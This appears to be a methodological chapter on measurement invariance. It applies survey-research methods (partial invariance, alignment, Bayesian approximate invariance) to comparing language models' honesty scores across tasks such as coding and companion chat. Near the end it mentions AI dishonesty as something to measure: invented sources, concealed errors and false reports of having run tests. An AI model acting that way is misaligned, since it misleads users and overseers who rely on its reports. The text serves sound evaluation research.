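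| None | Whether average honesty rose or fell | Estimated trait means and their uncertainty |

The rankings and differences in the table hold only if any shift in the items is the same for every model. After a scalar failure, an overall score across contexts is hard to interpret. If a model scores 3.6 in coding and 3.1 in companion chat, its average of 3.35 combines two scales with different zero points. Didenko and colleagues advise researchers to report value scores together with the mix of items that produced them. The mix of tasks is worth reporting too, because the overall score also depends on it.

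Passing the scalar test may not be enough to compare trait means if each item has only two possible scores, such as honest and dishonest. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that a correct scalar model supports these comparisons for items with several ordered categories, but not for items with two. Suppose a model answers honestly whenever a hidden response exceeds 0.5, and its trait level is zero in both contexts. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1 in coding and 2 in chat, the model answers honestly 31% of the time in coding and 40% in chat. Because a two-category item has only one threshold, the data can't show whether the rate is higher in chat because the residual varies more or because the trait level is higher.

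### Letting the faulty item differ

The most common remedy is partial invariance, in which some loadings and intercepts stay equal across contexts and the rest can differ. Zheng credits Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén (1989) with showing that partial scalar invariance is enough to identify differences in trait means. The handbook chapter *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains that the method treats small differences between groups as exactly zero and estimates the large ones freely.

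For example, the fourth item of the four-item honesty scale has an intercept of 3.0 in coding but 2.2 in chat, and nothing else about the items differs. The table gives the results if average honesty stays the same and if it falls by 0.3 units. The fourth row assumes that all items have the same residual variance.

| | Honesty unchanged | Honesty falls by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers in chat, items 1 to 4 | 3.00, 3.00, 3.00, 2.20 | 2.70, 2.76, 2.73, 1.99 |
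| Fall in the scale score | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Fall in honesty implied by the raw score | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Estimated fall with all intercepts equal | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Estimated fall with the fourth intercept free | 0 | 0.30 |

If honesty is the same across contexts and the fourth item's intercept is free to differ, the factor model attributes the 0.2-point gap to that item and estimates no difference in honesty. The raw averages are still 0.2 points apart, so the researcher should compare the estimated trait means or add 0.2 to every chat score. Freeing the intercept reduces the scalar model's degrees of freedom from ten to nine.

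The accuracy of the result depends on the anchor items. One anchor is enough for the calculation, but with two or three, researchers can check whether the anchors agree. In Zheng's data, correcting the measurement model also strengthened the links between authoritarianism and policy attitudes, so faulty items can hide a relationship as well as create a false gap.

Choosing which items to free is another source of error, because an item can look faulty by chance. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) examined questions about trust in 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Some faults recurred among the 12 countries that took part in every round. For example, the question about whether people are fair often had an unusual loading in France. But many other faults appeared in some rounds and not others, even though the countries and questions were the same. A researcher with enough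 language models could use half of the models to choose which items to free and the other half to check that choice.

Partial invariance becomes harder to interpret with more than two contexts. If the first three items of an honesty scale are invariant between coding and chat, but only the last two are invariant between coding and news writing, the two comparisons cover different parts of honesty. The researcher should report which items support each comparison.

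### Deleting items changes the question

Deleting the fourth item would also remove the false gap. Freeing its intercept already excludes it from the comparison of averages, but the item can still help distinguish more honest models from less honest ones within each context. If it is the only item about volunteering unwelcome truths, either remedy leaves that part of honesty out of the comparison.

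*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) provides a way to separate the effect of losing items from the effect of adjusting them. The study reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, which used 12 items to measure four parts of trustworthiness. Loadings matched across groups but intercepts did not, and a partial-invariance model did not converge. Alignment, which estimates group means while allowing for differences between items, gave usable results for only two of the four parts, benevolence and openness, so six items remained.

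| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Countries or regions that changed rank | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 items and the six remaining items | .971 | 62 of 68 | 3 places |
| The six items before and after alignment | .995 | 36 of 68 | 1 place |

Most of the reordering came from losing half of the items. This loss was also the main reason that a negative association between trust in scientists and populist attitudes towards science did not reappear with the aligned scores. The regression results differed significantly between the 12-item score and both six-item scores, but not between the two six-item scores. A researcher who compared only the original and final results could easily have blamed non-invariance for a change that came mainly from measuring a narrower construct.

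### Alignment and approximate invariance

Freeing items one by one becomes impractical when there are many groups, so Asparouhov and Muthén proposed the alignment method in 2014. The researcher first fits the configural model, with separate loadings and intercepts in each group. An algorithm then searches for the trait means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups. The aligned model tends to have a few large differences rather than many small ones, and it fits the data as well as the configural model.

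Approximate Bayesian invariance instead allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups. The researcher sets a prior, usually a normal distribution centred on zero, for how far each group's values may deviate. A normal prior penalises the square of each deviation, so it penalises one large difference heavily and tends to spread it over several items.

The honesty scale shows how this changes the answer. Suppose average honesty is the same in coding and chat, and the researcher knows the loadings. Whatever change in average honesty the researcher assumes, some intercept differences between the two contexts remain. The table adds up these differences in two ways. Summing the square roots of their absolute values approximates the alignment method, while summing their squares corresponds to using a normal prior with the same variance for every item when the sample is large.

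| Assumed change in honesty | Remaining intercept differences, items 1 to 4 | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, −0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| −0.19 | 0.19, 0.15, 0.17, −0.67 | 2.06 | 0.53 |
| −1.14 | 1.14, 0.91, 1.03, 0 | 3.04 | 3.20 |

The sum of the square roots is lowest when honesty doesn't change, so alignment gives the right answer. The sum of the squares is lowest when honesty falls by 0.19, so the normal prior gives the wrong one. The normal prior would do better if every item had shifted a little in a random direction, because there would be no outliers. Four items can't show which pattern is typical, so the researcher has to justify the choice of method on other grounds. Both methods give the wrong answer if chat lowers every item in proportion to its loading.

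Bratt reports that Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually valid if no more than 20% of the parameters differ between groups, and later accepted higher percentages. In the honesty scale, one intercept differs out of eight loadings and intercepts, or 12.5%. But the percentage would be the same if that intercept had fallen by three points instead of 0.8, so it doesn't measure how much the difference distorts the comparison.

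Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, applied both methods to answers that about 90,000 people in 60 countries gave to three questions about what is essential to democracy. The Bayesian model fitted poorly with prior variances of 0.01 or less. A variance of 0.01 means expecting about 95% of deviations to be smaller than 0.2. The fit became acceptable at 0.05, but Sokolov warned that a prior this loose may not recover the countries' means precisely. He concluded that approximate scalar invariance was implausible.

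Alignment flagged 101 of the 360 country-specific loadings and intercepts, or 28%. Yet in simulated data based on the aligned results, the true and estimated country means correlated above .99, and Sokolov judged the scale reasonably comparable across most of the countries. The simulation assumed that alignment had found the right pattern of differences, so it shows only that the means can be estimated precisely if that assumption is correct.

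### Explaining a shift with features of the task

A researcher can also try to model why an item shifts. In moderated non-linear factor analysis, loadings and intercepts depend on measured features of the respondent or context. For the fourth honesty item, the intercept might depend on how distressed the user is, on a scale z from 0 to 1:

intercept = 3.0 − 0.8z

This model gives an intercept of 3.0 for a calm user in a coding job and 2.2 for a very distressed user in companion chat. It also predicts an intercept of 2.6 for a moderately distressed customer, which the researcher can check with new data. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, recommend this kind of model because it makes invariance an interesting part of the research instead of a "gateway test" that researchers must pass before doing anything else.

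In *Context Matters*, Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026) applied a related multilevel method to survey data on concern for other people in 21 European Union countries. They found that features such as the inflow of immigrants and a country's cultural orientation help explain why questions about immigrants and Europeans work differently across countries. But countries differ in many ways at once, and researchers can't assign them different levels of immigration.

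Language models make this easier, because a researcher can place a distressed user in a coding job and a calm one in companion chat. If the fourth intercept changes with the user's distress in both tasks, distress is a better explanation than the task. The researcher still needs anchor items, since distress could also change the model's honesty.

### Does the failure change the conclusion?

A statistically significant failure can have a trivial effect on scores. To measure the effect on the scale average, a researcher can calculate how much the score would change between contexts for a model whose trait stayed the same:

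effect at trait level η = average over items of [(τ_B − τ_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)η]

For the shifted fourth intercept, this is −0.2 at every trait level. If honesty has a standard deviation of 0.5 across models and each item's residual variance is 0.16, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the shift is about 0.43 standard deviations. This is large enough to matter for most comparisons.

When a loading changes, an average effect can be misleading. If only the first loading falls, from 1.0 to 0.6, the scale score falls by 0.1 for a model at η = 1 and rises by 0.1 for a model at η = −1. The average effect across models is zero if their average trait level is zero. A researcher should therefore report the effect at several trait levels.

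If the score decides whether a developer may release a model, the number of changed decisions is more informative. Suppose honesty and the residuals are normally distributed and average honesty is zero in both contexts. The shifted intercept then has these effects:

| Pass mark | Models passing in coding | Models passing in chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 66% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 96% |

The same fault matters much more when the pass mark is close to the average score.

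The researcher should also repeat the analysis with the suspect items free. In the earlier example in which honesty fell by 0.3 units, the three estimates were 0.54, 0.49 and 0.30. All three support the claim that honesty fell, though they differ in size. When honesty was unchanged, the estimates were 0.24, 0.19 and zero, so the claim that it fell depended entirely on how the researcher treated one item.

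Bratt ran this kind of check on 546,954 responses from 39 countries. In each round of the survey, simple country averages for social and political trust correlated with alignment-based scores at about .98 or higher. Bratt concludes that simple averages can be good enough for describing differences between countries. But for political trust over time within a single country, the correlation was lower, at .90 in the United Kingdom and .79 in Belgium. Similarly, a method that ranks many models well in one context may misrepresent how one model changes between tasks.

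Simple averages also made the results look too certain. In the latest round, the overlap between countries' confidence intervals for political trust was 5.5% with simple averages and 10.1% with alignment-based scores. Bratt therefore recommends simple averages for describing groups but not for more advanced analyses.

### Is invariance necessary at all?

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) found metric invariance across countries for the short Schwartz questionnaire on human values used in the European Social Survey. Metric invariance is not enough to compare countries' average values.

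Wightman and colleagues gave this questionnaire and other survey questions to ten language models and measured how close the models' answers were to those of people in 30 countries. Their measure uses the raw distance between two ratings, so a country could look closer to a model partly because its people use the rating scale differently. Metric invariance doesn't rule this out.

The index of emancipative values combines 12 items about autonomy, equality, sexual and reproductive choice, and people's say in public decisions. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested it in ten cultural zones and found that in every zone at least one item had a weak, negative or non-significant loading. Only the items on the acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality were comparable across countries, and only under approximate Bayesian invariance. If comparisons require invariance,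 researchers should compare countries only on those three items, not on the full index.

Welzel, who created the index, rejects that conclusion. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) call non-invariance an overstated problem. One of their arguments is that when nearly everyone in a country chooses the top answer on a rating scale with a fixed top and bottom, the answers have little room to vary, and their correlations change. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert go further and describe non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact of differences between group averages on such scales.

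This argument applies well to language models, which often score near the top of safety tests. Suppose an honesty item follows the same logistic curve in coding and chat, with a discrimination of 1.5, but models answer honestly 50% of the time in coding and 95% in chat. The curve's slope is about 0.38 at 50% and only 0.07 at 95%. A factor model that assumes a straight line would estimate a much smaller loading in chat and fail the metric test, although the item hadn't changed and the models really were more honest. An item response model that allows for the curve would fix this problem. But a ceiling effect can't explain every failure, such as one where three items keep the same average and a fourth falls from 3.0 to 2.2 on a six-point scale.

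Welzel and colleagues also argue that a value index needn't reflect a single trait. It can be a formative measure, a total that the researcher defines by choosing its parts. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which is the sum of what someone drinks even if beer and wine drinking are uncorrelated. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute that values work this way, and Sokolov argues that emancipative values are better understood as a trait.

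For language models, what can be compared depends on the claim. A researcher could count invented sources, concealed errors and false reports of having run a test, and compare the total per thousand requests in coding and chat. The three acts needn't be correlated, because a claim about this total concerns only how often they occur. The researcher still has to detect them equally well in both tasks and decide how to handle differences in opportunity, since models rarely have a reason to run tests in companion chat. But a claim that the model is less honest in chat, and will probably be less honest there in other ways too, assumes that these acts reflect a common trait, and the researcher needs evidence for that trait.

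Another argument from Welzel and colleagues is that errors in individual answers largely disappear when researchers average over thousands of people. This is true of random error. Sokolov's notes on formative measures separate it from an error u that everyone in a group shares:

average observed score = average true score + u

Adding respondents doesn't reduce u. Similarly, a million more runs would give a very precise estimate of the 0.2-point gap caused by the shifted honesty item, but wouldn't remove the gap.

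Bratt found a real example in survey data from the COVID-19 pandemic. In one round, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires, and expressed trust in those countries fell sharply for that round, probably because people no longer felt pressure to give an interviewer an acceptable answer. Averaging didn't remove the effect, and the invariance test didn't detect it. Alignment flagged fewer of the parameters for political trust in that round (18%) than in the round before (27%) or after (23%). This weakens both the case for ignoring systematic error and the claim that passing an invariance test guarantees comparability.

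Critics of invariance testing often rely on external evidence instead. Kusano, Napier and Jost argued in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2025 that strict requirements can hide theoretically meaningful differences between countries. They proposed checking whether countries' scores correlate with outside measures that theory links to those scores. Welzel and colleagues had used this approach earlier, and Fischer, Karl and colleagues objected to it in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. According to Yang and Ma's summary, Meuleman and colleagues also emphasise that non-invariance can distort such correlations in ways that are hard to distinguish from real differences.

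Sterner and Goretzko tested the approach in *The mismeasure of comparability* (2026), using simulations based on the data that Kusano and colleagues used. They agree that comparisons shouldn't require invariance, but found that shifts in items can weaken, inflate or suppress the correlations. To see how shifts can weaken a correlation, suppose models' true honesty correlates at 0.6 with an independent measure of conduct across many task contexts. Suppose also that item shifts unrelated to honesty or conduct add half as much variance to the scores as honesty does. With no other measurement error, the scores would correlate with conduct at about 0.49.

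| Correlation of the shifts with conduct | Correlation of the scores with conduct |
|---|---|
| 0 | .49 |
| +0.6 | .84 |
| −0.6 | .14 |

The strongest correlation here comes from faulty items that happen to shift in the same direction as conduct, so a researcher who treated a strong correlation as evidence of validity would prefer this faulty scale to a sound one. Correlating scores with conduct across contexts also requires many contexts. With only five, a correlation must exceed about .88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and existing studies of language models have compared few tasks. Comparing scores with conduct within each context is more useful, because a researcher can test many models in the same context.

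Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) also argue that invariance isn't a prerequisite for comparing groups. According to Bratt, they accept that testing helps researchers understand their data, but say it can't replace non-statistical work to show that a measure means the same thing in each group. The honesty example supports some of their scepticism. Alignment estimated no change and the normal prior estimated a fall of 0.19, because the two methods make different assumptions about how items depart from invariance. Fit statistics alone couldn't show which assumption is right.

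When invariance fails, a developer can still compare the percentage of honest answers a model gives to a fixed set of 40 requests in each task, even if some requests are harder in chat. A claim that the model itself is less honest in chat needs more support, because it depends on which requests work the same way in both tasks. The researcher should name those requests, explain why they are likely to work the same way, and report the result under at least one other reasonable choice of requests.
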